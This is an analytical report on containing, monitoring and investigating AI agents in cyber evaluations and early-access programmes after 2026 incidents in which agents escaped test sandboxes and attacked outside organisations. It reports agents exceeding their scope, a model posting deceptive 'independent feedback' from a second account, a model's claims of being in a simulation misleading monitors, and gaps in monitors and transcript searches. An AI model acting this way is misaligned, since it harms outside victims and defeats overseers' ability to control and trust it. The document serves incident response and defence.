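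When a run succeeds in connecting to the outside, evaluators should pause other runs too, because the connection usually reveals a fault in the environment that thousands of them may share. AISI stopped all related evaluations, not only the run that set off the alarm, and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the three break-ins the next day. If it had waited for proof, the remaining evaluations would have kept running with the same possible fault.

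Shutting down one machine may not stop an agent, because it can act through several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this problem. The person who stops a run therefore also has to revoke the agent's credentials and end any programs it started elsewhere. The evaluator may not control an account that the agent opened on an outside website, and only the website's owner can be sure of closing it.

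Whoever stops a run should also preserve the evidence. The American agencies call for organisations to keep the model weights and the environment as far as an investigation requires. An evaluator that automatically deletes each sandbox after use needs an exception for runs the monitor has ended. The evaluator can disconnect the machine and save a copy before deleting anything.

Even with automatic stops, someone on duty needs the authority to end a run on suspicion, at any hour, without first reaching a manager or the other company. If they have to justify each unnecessary stop afterwards, they may hesitate over the next one.

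Restarting a run should take longer than stopping it. The agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logging, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting it, because the fault that let the first agent out may still be there.

### Who should watch

The evaluator is the natural choice as the main monitor when a test runs on its machines. But the developer knows how the same model behaves with other partners, so it may recognise a pattern that the evaluator is seeing for the first time.

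Monitors can fail, so it is safer to have two that rely on different records. Suppose each company's monitor catches 90 per cent of bad runs and their misses are independent. Together they catch 99 per cent if either alarm ends the run, but only 81 per cent if both have to agree. The gain from a second monitor will be smaller when both read the same transcript. Letting either company stop the run roughly doubles the false alarms, which is tolerable if both monitors have the scope. Each monitor also needs its own entry and owner in the responsibility table.

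Confidentiality limits what the companies can show each other, so a developer may give its partner only a summary of the model's reasoning, as happened with AISI in July. One summary, which Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows that the Mythos 5 agent planned to post a comment from its second account a few minutes after its own comment, so that the second one would look like "independent feedback". A monitor reading that summary during the run could have recognised the deception, but the evaluator cannot know what other summaries leave out.

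The evaluator also has information to protect. If a developer sees every task and its solution, it could train a later model on them and spoil the test. An evaluator that works for several developers must also keep each developer's transcripts confidential from the others.

The companies can avoid much of this by sharing alarms instead of records. The evaluator could give the developer the list of permitted addresses and actions, which need not reveal the solution. The developer could then run its own monitor over the full reasoning and send back only the time of any suspicious action and the rule it broke. The evaluator could not check such an alarm for itself, but it could stop the run and ask for the evidence afterwards.

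An independent institute may still object to a developer watching its tests live. The developer would learn how the institute works and could end a run that was about to make the developer's model look bad. An automated monitor that shows the developer's staff nothing until it raises an alarm would reduce the first problem. For the second, the institute could publish how many runs the developer stopped and why.

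## Tracing a failure and notifying those affected

When a monitor ends a run, the developer and the evaluator know about the agent in that run. Other agents may have worked in the same faulty environment, perhaps for other customers, and people outside the test may not know that a model has been in their systems. Once the companies started looking in the summer of 2026, they found such runs and sent warnings within days, but the earliest break-in had by then gone unnoticed for about six months.

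### What to do after an alarm

Suppose a testing firm finds that an agent meant to attack the fictional company Halden Freight has reached a real server. The firm stops the related runs and preserves the evidence. It also asks the developer to keep the exact version of the model, because investigators may want to restart it from points in the transcripts, as Anthropic did.

The evaluator should call the developer the day it notices a problem, while it is still searching for other affected runs. The developer may have more evidence and may have given the same model to other partners. If the developer notices the problem first, it should call the evaluator just as quickly, because only the evaluator can fix a fault in its own network and warn its other customers.

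Victims need an early warning too, from whichever company can identify them. A useful warning lists the times of the intrusion, the addresses and accounts the agent used, the data it read or changed, and the passwords to replace. Victims may have their own legal deadlines. European data protection law, for instance, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator after it learns of a personal data breach.

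Sometimes nobody can list everyone affected, but a platform such as a package registry may be able to warn users the developer can't identify. For example, after 15 systems ran a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, Anthropic gave the team behind the Python registry technical details for recognising the attack.

Publication comes last, since a public account could draw attackers to a weakness the victim hasn't yet repaired. But it doesn't have to wait until the investigation is finished. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so if OpenAI had waited another month, the network at Irregular might have stayed open that much longer.

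### From the first search to the last disclosure

The table shows how the main events unfolded in 2026. The companies have not explained every interval, so some entries in the last column are inferences. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) dates Meta's confirmation to the first week of August. The October entry refers to AISI's follow-up report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day.

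| Date | Event | What the timing depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' attack on Hugging Face | A separate incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review old transcripts and halts its cyber evaluations | OpenAI's disclosure |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | One day of searching |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and three affected organisations | A weekend came in between |
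| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | Notice from Anthropic, then probably a search of other customers' runs |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account | Notice to the victims, one of which it still could not reach |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account of the tests at Irregular and AISI; AISI publishes its own | AISI had told OpenAI the day before |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident at Irregular | Unknown |
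| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its findings | Comments from its customers |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January | The July review had missed the transcripts |
| 23 October | Anthropic and AISI publish further work on AISI's test | Experiments on the models involved |

Discovery took far longer than notification. Anthropic took three days to notify the victims of the incidents it found in July, but the January break-in did not become public until more than seven months after it happened. Monitoring during the run, or a proper search of the records in February, would have helped those victims far more than faster notification.

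Anthropic deserves more criticism for waiting four days after halting its own tests to notify Irregular. Other customers' tests could have continued on the same open network during that time. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and corrected the problem that day. If he meant the day Irregular learned of it, Irregular might have closed the network four days earlier had Anthropic called on 23 July. Anthropic may have wanted to confirm the facts first, but it should have shared its suspicion once that was strong enough to stop its own tests.

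A company's warning can also fail to reach the people affected. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation, and it did not report until September that it had notified all affected parties. When a victim does not answer, the investigator may have to try the victim's hosting company or a national cybersecurity agency.

The table can include only incidents that became public. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Where no law requires disclosure, outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases remain private.

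### Why Anthropic had to search twice

To finish its July review of 141,006 runs quickly, Anthropic used an "agentic search", which generally means that an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found the January break-in among them.

The July review therefore failed at selecting the runs. The January transcripts were not among those it checked, so reading the transcripts better would not have helped. Anthropic's July post described the 141,006 simply as runs where Claude could have reached the internet, and readers could easily have assumed these were all such runs. Publishing early was still right, because it let the company warn people about three incidents before the search was complete. But the post should have explained how the company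 chose the runs and said that there might be others.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as in July. These included all of the transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents started by another agent), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

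Anthropic had too many transcripts to read closely, so it searched them in two stages. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 per cent of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This method corrects the main mistake of July. Anthropic searched the transcripts for traces of the internet instead of first deciding which tests could have reached it, so it no longer excluded runs because it was wrong about a test's network.

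Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would catch an unknown one. If a search misses one incident in five, it will still find all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. A harder test would hide invented incidents among the transcripts and have staff who don't know about them run the search.

Some failures could escape both stages. A program that connects to the internet in the background may leave no address in the transcript, so the connection would appear only in the network log. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the work of other Claude models. Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation had already misled some of Anthropic's newer monitors, and similar claims could mislead a Claude reviewer.

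Each evaluator also has to search its own records, since a developer's archive may not show what happened on the evaluator's machines. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Given Anthropic's experience, the initial result should be treated as provisional.

### What a run record should contain

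Anthropic's search would have been easier if it could have looked up every run that used the faulty setup. The commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each run for this purpose. The table applies the commentary's list of entries to an invented run from the Halden Freight exercise and adds two useful ones, the connection test result and the approval.

| What to record | Example | What investigators can learn from it |
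|---|---|---|
| Run number and dates | Run 1,412, 9 to 10 November | Whether the run took place while the fault existed |
| Version of the environment and harness | Sandbox image 14, harness 3.2 | Which runs used a faulty version |
| Network policy in force | All outbound traffic blocked | Whether the agent had a way out |
| Connection test | Passed two minutes before the start | Whether anyone checked the policy |
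| Targets | 10.20.0.0/24, "Halden Freight" | Whether a name or address belonged to somebody real |
| Model and safeguards | Exact model version; cyber classifiers off, biology classifiers on | Whether the settings matched the agreement |
| Tenancy (what the customer shares with others) | Own sandboxes, shared package mirror | Which customers a fault in a shared service could affect |
| Evidence | Location of the transcript and network log, with their deletion dates | Whether proof still exists |
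| Approval | Evaluator's security chief, 6 November | Who accepted the risk |

Suppose the firm discovers in March that sandbox image 14 left IPv6 traffic open. It looks up the image in its records and finds 600 runs for three customers over nine days. Staff can start with the logs of those runs, and the firm can tell each customer which of its runs used the image. Without the records, the firm would have to work out from old emails and deployment logs when the image was in use, and the engineers who know may have left.

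SC Media asks for the "effective" network policy, meaning the one actually in force. A record of only the intended policy will repeat the original mistake. At Irregular, such a record would have stated that the environment had no internet access, so a search for runs with internet access would have found none of the incidents. Software should therefore write the record from the running system and include the result of the connection test.

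The record also has to cover supporting software. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a program that fetched packages, so an investigator who learns of such a flaw needs to know which version of the program each run used. The developer will have to supply some of this information, because an evaluator that calls a model by API cannot always see which model version or classifiers are active on the developer's servers.

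### A right to ask later

These records help a customer only if the evaluator has to use them on the customer's behalf. SC Media writes that most contracts require a vendor to report problems with the customer's own test, such as someone accessing its data or exposing its password. It says evaluators should also notify a customer of any material defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, even if another customer's test revealed it.

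The notice would list the affected runs with their dates and times, identify the control that failed, and state whether there was any traffic to outside networks. It would also distinguish the evidence the evaluator has examined from the evidence it has yet to find. That would have been useful in July, when Anthropic had searched many but not all of its runs.

SC Media also proposes a right to retrospective mapping. After an evaluator finds a serious defect, a customer could ask the evaluator to compare the customer's past runs with the faulty configuration and report the result. Large developers can often get this information informally. A smaller company that bought one test six months ago has less influence and may never hear about the defect.

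The right is of little use once the records are gone, so the contract should require the evaluator to keep them even after the engagement ends.

A customer also cannot easily check an evaluator's claim that none of the customer's runs were affected. The evaluator could reduce this problem by giving the customer a copy of each run record at the time of the test. If the evaluator later announced that image 14 was faulty, every customer could search its own copies. Confidentiality is not a serious obstacle, because each customer would receive only its own records and could learn that it shared a service without learning with whom.

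The evaluator would still decide whether a defect is "material", and it has a commercial reason to apply the term narrowly. A contract can settle the clearest cases beforehand, for instance by defining any unplanned route to the internet as material, whether or not an agent is known to have used it.

### One issue or many incidents

How an evaluator groups incidents also affects what it tells the public. Irregular argued in its mid-August findings that the cases its customers had disclosed were "not materially separate incidents", however many outsiders they affected, and it did not give a total. Earlier that month, a spokesperson had told Martin that it was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether the flaw had affected other customers.

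Irregular describes a single issue where its customers report several incidents. Anthropic alone now reports four, and OpenAI and Meta have each reported a break-in. The right number depends on the purpose. An engineer repairing the network needs the number of faults, while a researcher studying how often models leave their scope needs the number of runs. The public most needs to know how many organisations the models broke into, which Irregular has not said. Irregular published an incident rate but not the number of simulations, so readers cannot calculate a total.

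The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports objections from several security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular described a single issue in its postmortem and, two paragraphs later, a problem behind "many different incidents by multiple organizations". He said a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the postmortem "full of excuses".

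Woodward's most important criticism is that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post. The post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no criteria for judging whether they had worked. He also objected to the statement that Irregular had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, so the statement could be true even though the models had broken into other companies.

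Some of the criticism of Irregular's post goes too far. Irregular attributed the matching domain name to human error, added that the domain was little known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Woodward thinks only one of these can be the cause, but the first two are compatible because a person is more likely to overlook an obscure domain. The post doesn't give the registration date needed to support the third. The Record also sees a possible contradiction in Irregular's plan to expand manual review after calling such review insufficient for the volume of traffic, but the plan is consistent with that statement if people check only what software has flagged.

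Irregular has one good reason for caution, which is that a total could expose a customer. If it had announced ten incidents when the public knew of six, journalists would have asked every AI company about the other four. But Irregular could have agreed with its customers to publish a total by a fixed date, giving each of them time to disclose first. It could also have said how many outside organisations had received a warning. The Record notes that Irregular did not say in its post whether those organisations had been warned, although OpenAI had already reported that affected third parties were notified in its case.

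AISI's disclosure shows that an evaluator can publish much more than Irregular did. According to The Record, AISI used its technical report to name the models, give the number and nature of the incidents and when they were detected, and promise an independent review. The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular because AISI is a public body without paying customers to protect, but it is reasonable for details that concern only Irregular's own work, such as when Irregular learned of the fault and what it changed.

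### METR's investigation of the Claude incidents

Developers and evaluators both have a stake in how the public sees a failure, so an outside investigation is useful even when they publish a lot about it. METR is examining the Claude incidents and had already investigated OpenAI's. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

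The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of the report as reposted by beSpacific (2026), a research blog. They did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. Their work could therefore help explain the agents' behaviour, but not show how well OpenAI had traced the failure. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted no information important to METR's conclusions.

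The terms for the Claude incidents are broader. METR has an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it check whether Anthropic's own search missed anything. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. In July, when the two organisations were still in talks, Anthropic also expected to let METR run the models involved.

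The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse under different conditions. METR also wants investigators to look for causes in the model's training, and wants outsiders to be able to run the models and analyse training data for this purpose. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Its summary of the agreement mentions transcripts and staff but not training data, and METR would struggle to check that result without the data.

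The summary also omits the terms of publication. In October, Anthropic gave METR's embedded team the right to publish findings with narrow redactions, but those terms may not apply to an investigation agreed a month earlier. This could matter a great deal, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's separate study of the company's research speed.

METR's independence also has limits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations, but it still depends on AI companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could withdraw it. METR's November study openly criticised Anthropic's public risk report, so there is little sign so far that this dependence has made it timid.

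METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by early November. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR released a report on Anthropic the next day, but that report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

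METR may be able to add the most on the January incident. Anthropic has assessed it only preliminarily, because the company found the transcripts late and they involve an early version of an older model. Anthropic considers the incident no more severe than the other three, and METR is to examine all four.

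## Early-access customers, cloud hosts and the security of partners

An evaluator can delete the sandbox when a test ends after a few days, but early-access customers such as banks, power companies and security firms may use a model with lowered safeguards on real systems for months. They cannot seal those systems off, so the developer depends more on choosing customers carefully, limiting what each can do, and having a record of their use to check later.

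### Who gets a model with fewer cyber safeguards

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a small group of organisations that secure important software access to its Mythos Preview model. The same users received its successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has since opened a wider route to access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers authorised attacks.

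| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
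| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with permission | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Single sign-on; a list of permitted network addresses for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, by default |

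Anthropic asks for more evidence as the work becomes riskier. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show either a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, among other things. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

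Many of the security conditions are promises. Applicants "attest" that they have the controls in place, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to inspect them. Software enforces a few of the conditions. For customers who use the API directly, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's requirements, and if a Red Team customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access. Direct API customers in the two higher tiers must turn off API keys, and Anthropic will stop allowing these customers to use keys in Defense Access on 15 December. They can instead use a system that issues short-lived credentials to approved programs.

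OpenAI says that approval alone does not lower any safeguards, because an administrator must also enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. With GPT-6.1 Terra, each request must also explicitly specify reduced refusals, or the standard safeguards apply. With some earlier models, a request that left this out got the customer's highest approved tier. The newer default is safer because an employee who forgets the setting gets an unnecessary refusal rather than safeguards that are lower than the work requires. What each tier allows also depends on the model. Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but would need Red to get them on the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

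These conditions mainly protect against the wrong person using the model. They do much less to stop a legitimate user's agent from going out of scope, as happened in the summer's tests. In August Anthropic said it was developing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, alongside those it had written for cyber evaluators, and would share more soon. It does not appear to have published them by mid-November. The verification programme's public requirements include outbound network controls, which would help to contain an agent, but they do not tell a customer to state the scope in each prompt, monitor the agent's actions or test an emergency stop.

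A customer needs such rules at least as much as an evaluator does. If a bank uses an AI agent to test its payment system, the agent starts inside a real network, where it may find working passwords and connections to suppliers. The bank can authorise attacks on its own machines but usually not on a supplier's. It should give the agent separate credentials that work only on the agreed systems, and use a monitor that checks the agent's actions against those limits.

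### Giving customers the results without the model

Customers can also benefit from a powerful model without being able to prompt it. Since August, Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, has been able to use Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch.

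Anthropic applies the same idea to firms that serve their own customers. A firm can apply to run a managed service, where its staff use the model and hand over finished work, or to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Each service or product needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bans all use of Daybreak for customers and directs firms that want to offer such services to a separate partner programme.

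Restricting the output makes it hard for a customer to request an attack, but the model still reads the customer's material. For example, someone could hide instructions in the code that a tool scans and try to make the agent act against the tool's owner. The firm therefore still has to limit what the agent can access while it works.

### What the developer can see and take back

By default, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain data to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to stricter data rules, sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Mythos and Fable models. Automated systems examine the stored prompts and answers. Customers with an exemption can use it in the programme for internal work.

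Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A government may also interrupt access. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls. A hospital or bank that relies on such a model for defence needs a plan for losing access suddenly.

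Withdrawing access only affects future use. The customer keeps any exploits the model has written and any list of weaknesses it has found. OpenAI's contract gives customers a financial reason to be careful with their access. Under the programme's addendum, a customer must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if somebody uses the customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms. The usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. On a plain reading, this could include a thief's use of a stolen key. Government bodies that cannot legally accept the clause are exempt.

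Even with these measures, OpenAI does not expect to stop every abuse. It says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the measures reduce the risk in combination with its other cyber safeguards.

### Who keeps the records on a cloud platform

A customer may reach the same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which places a third company between the developer and the user. Amazon's service, Bedrock, separates the developer from the traffic most clearly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts.

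AWS also detects abuse itself. It may run automated checks for violations of its own terms or the developer's, email the account holder with questions, and suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from customers with no data retention. Since Anthropic has no access to the accounts where Bedrock runs the models, AWS presumably operates those classifiers as part of the software it received.

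The rules on records differ by model as well as by platform. In the table, the Bedrock entries come from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the others come from Anthropic. The entry for who reviews flags on Google's platform is an inference from who receives the data.

| Model and platform | Who stores prompts and answers | Who reviews what the systems flag |
|---|---|---|
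| Claude Fable, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nobody | Nobody can review the content later |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days, and only traffic that a classifier flags | AWS's automated systems |
| Models in Anthropic's cyber programme on Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Anthropic, after the customer turns on data sharing | Anthropic |

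Anthropic's policy also calls for 30-day retention for its Mythos and Fable models on Microsoft Foundry. But its set-up instructions for the cyber programme there include no data-sharing step like Google's and do not specify which company stores the prompts. Customers should confirm this in writing before an incident, because an investigator will need to know which company to ask.

The arrangements can also change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. AWS now calls that setting a legacy mode and says it does not share customers' content with model developers. A security team still using an incident plan written in June could therefore ask the wrong company for evidence.

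Bedrock refuses a request if the customer has set its account to retain no data and the model requires retention. This check is useful, but the setting applies separately in each of Amazon's regions, and when Bedrock processes a request in another region, it stores the retained data there. An investigator may therefore have to search several regions to reconstruct one agent's work.

Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Anthropic says that Bedrock does not yet support this. For now, it therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. AWS says that its own staff may review flagged traffic from the Fable models. The statements are compatible if Anthropic means a different kind of review, but neither company explains the difference.

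As a result, customers on Bedrock can get reduced cyber safeguards only if nobody keeps their prompts for later inspection. The exempt organisations may well be among the most carefully vetted, and the remaining classifiers still run. But if an exempt organisation's agent attacks an outsider, investigators will depend almost entirely on that organisation's own logs.

### How zero retention limits an investigation

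Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. This protects medical records, legal advice and trade secrets, but it also prevents the provider from reviewing what an agent did.

The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but a careful attacker can divide an attack into steps that look like ordinary research. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each step is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. After one such request, the chance that the account is malicious is only about 1 in 5,000. After ten, if the requests are independent evidence, it is about 1 in 11, which is high enough to justify a closer look. A system that evaluates each request separately cannot combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 1 in 5,000 after every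 such request.

Both developers accept this problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction by itself.

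Thirty days is still a short time to keep transcripts. If a customer's agent had caused something like the January break-in at Irregular, the provider's copy of the transcript would normally have been deleted in February, months before anyone thought to look. Anthropic's policy exempts data under a safety investigation, but only if someone opens the investigation before the thirty days are up.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers, is meant to preserve evidence of misuse without Anthropic storing it. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the material. Anthropic plans to make the system broadly available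 in the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, AWS says eligible customers will have zero retention on Fable models until 31 December.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also examines patterns across interactions. Zero-retention customers who use it must provide OpenAI with storage that the customers control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the one exception to zero retention is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them, as US law requires.

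The two designs may differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI receives a signal, whereas Anthropic describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". Alerting the customer works well when a thief has stolen its key, because it wants the thief caught, but less well when its own agent has broken into another company, because it then has a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it would also see such a flag.

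Another risk of customer-held logs is that an intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might delete them. The customer can reduce this risk by storing a copy that its ordinary administrators cannot alter. It should also keep the logs of high-risk agents well beyond the monitoring window, such as for the 12 months suggested above for evaluators.

### What happened to METR's keys and data

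Evaluators and early customers hold things that attackers want, including keys to models with safeguards turned off, transcripts from unreleased models and reports on weaknesses. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how a partner can lose control of some of them.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had meant to protect the server with a Google login, but a bug in the largely AI-written app silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The attacker then used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

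METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. It was used to running large tests and seeing strange errors from model providers, and not all users of its internal dashboard could see data on requests that had hit a usage limit. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill drew attention to the usage and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Developers that give evaluators generous free access should also set a usage alarm that alerts both organisations.

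Short-lived API keys would have offered only limited protection, because the attacker had also added a login key to the server. An API key that expired after seven days would have stopped someone who had only copied it, but an intruder who could still enter the server could have copied the replacement.

In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The attackers used agents to search for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The database behind it should have held nothing sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had got into it by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug.

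METR had taken down the vulnerable service early in its response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any private data. The case is a good reason to check a service before turning it back on, even when the reason for turning it off has passed.

METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. Keys to unreleased models and to models with their safeguards disabled are in the second most sensitive category, below information such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. This separation limited the damage in March because the researcher had no access to the top two categories. It failed in May because data was stored in the wrong place. A partner therefore needs to control who can open its protected storage and periodically search its less protected storage for sensitive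 material.

Since the incidents, METR has moved its public applications into a separate environment, hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and begun monitoring for unusual key use. It has also clarified its rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines.

### Keeping a partner's secrets

METR (2026) described how it protects information that developers share. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating that model can query it or see its answers. These researchers also use a private copy of the analysis software, so that colleagues cannot learn about the model from changes to the code.

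Much of the policy deals with mistakes in ordinary conversation. For example, if an employee confirms that METR has no access to one model but declines to comment on another, the listener may infer that METR has access to the second. A calendar entry displayed outside a meeting room can also reveal a developer's name. METR trains new staff with mock questions and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

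Its security measures also contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an auditor assesses whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a given date. A Type II report, which Anthropic accepts as evidence from in-house red teams, also tests whether the controls work over a period. Neither assessment is likely to reveal a researcher's personal server, so a developer should ask partners where their staff are allowed to use its keys.

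Too much secrecy can cause harm when a partner finds a weakness that other organisations share. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms for Project Glasswing so that partners could share findings and best practices with other companies and the public. An access agreement should separate information about the model, which the developer may have good reason to protect, from information about a flaw in somebody else's software, which the software's maintainers need to know.

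### When a contractor leaves

Suppose a contractor who worked on the Halden Freight tests leaves the testing firm on a Friday. The contractor could read the keys to an unreleased model whose cyber classifiers were off, had a login to the test servers, and kept some transcripts on a laptop. The table lists what the two companies should do, using the roles from the earlier responsibility table.

| What the contractor had | What to do | Who confirms it, and how |
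|---|---|---|
| Login to the firm's systems | Disable the account and end all open sessions | Firm's security chief; a test login fails |
| Keys to the unreleased model | Revoke every key the contractor could read and issue new ones | Developer's access manager; the old keys fail, and the logs show no unexplained use |
| Place in the developer's access programme | Remove the contractor from every workspace and role | Developer's access manager; the user list matches the firm's current team |
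| Login keys on cloud servers | Remove them, and investigate any key without a known owner | Firm's infrastructure lead; every remaining key belongs to a current employee or service |
| Agents and scheduled jobs | Stop them or give them a new owner | Firm's infrastructure lead; nothing runs under the old account |
| Official transcripts and run records | Move them to the firm's archive and keep them for the agreed period | Firm's records manager; staff can open a sample run |
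| Duplicate transcripts and reports | Delete them from the laptop, shared folders and personal accounts | Firm's records manager for company systems; the contractor signs for personal ones |
| Laptop | Collect it, check that the archive is complete, then wipe it | Firm's security chief; the device record shows the wipe |
| Project chats and documents | Remove access and remind the contractor in writing of the confidentiality terms | Firm's test lead; the member lists are up to date |

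The steps in the first three rows should happen ideally as soon as the contractor's work ends, and at most an hour later. The firm can sort through the files the following week, because deleting everything immediately might destroy the only record of a run that later turns out to have reached a real company.

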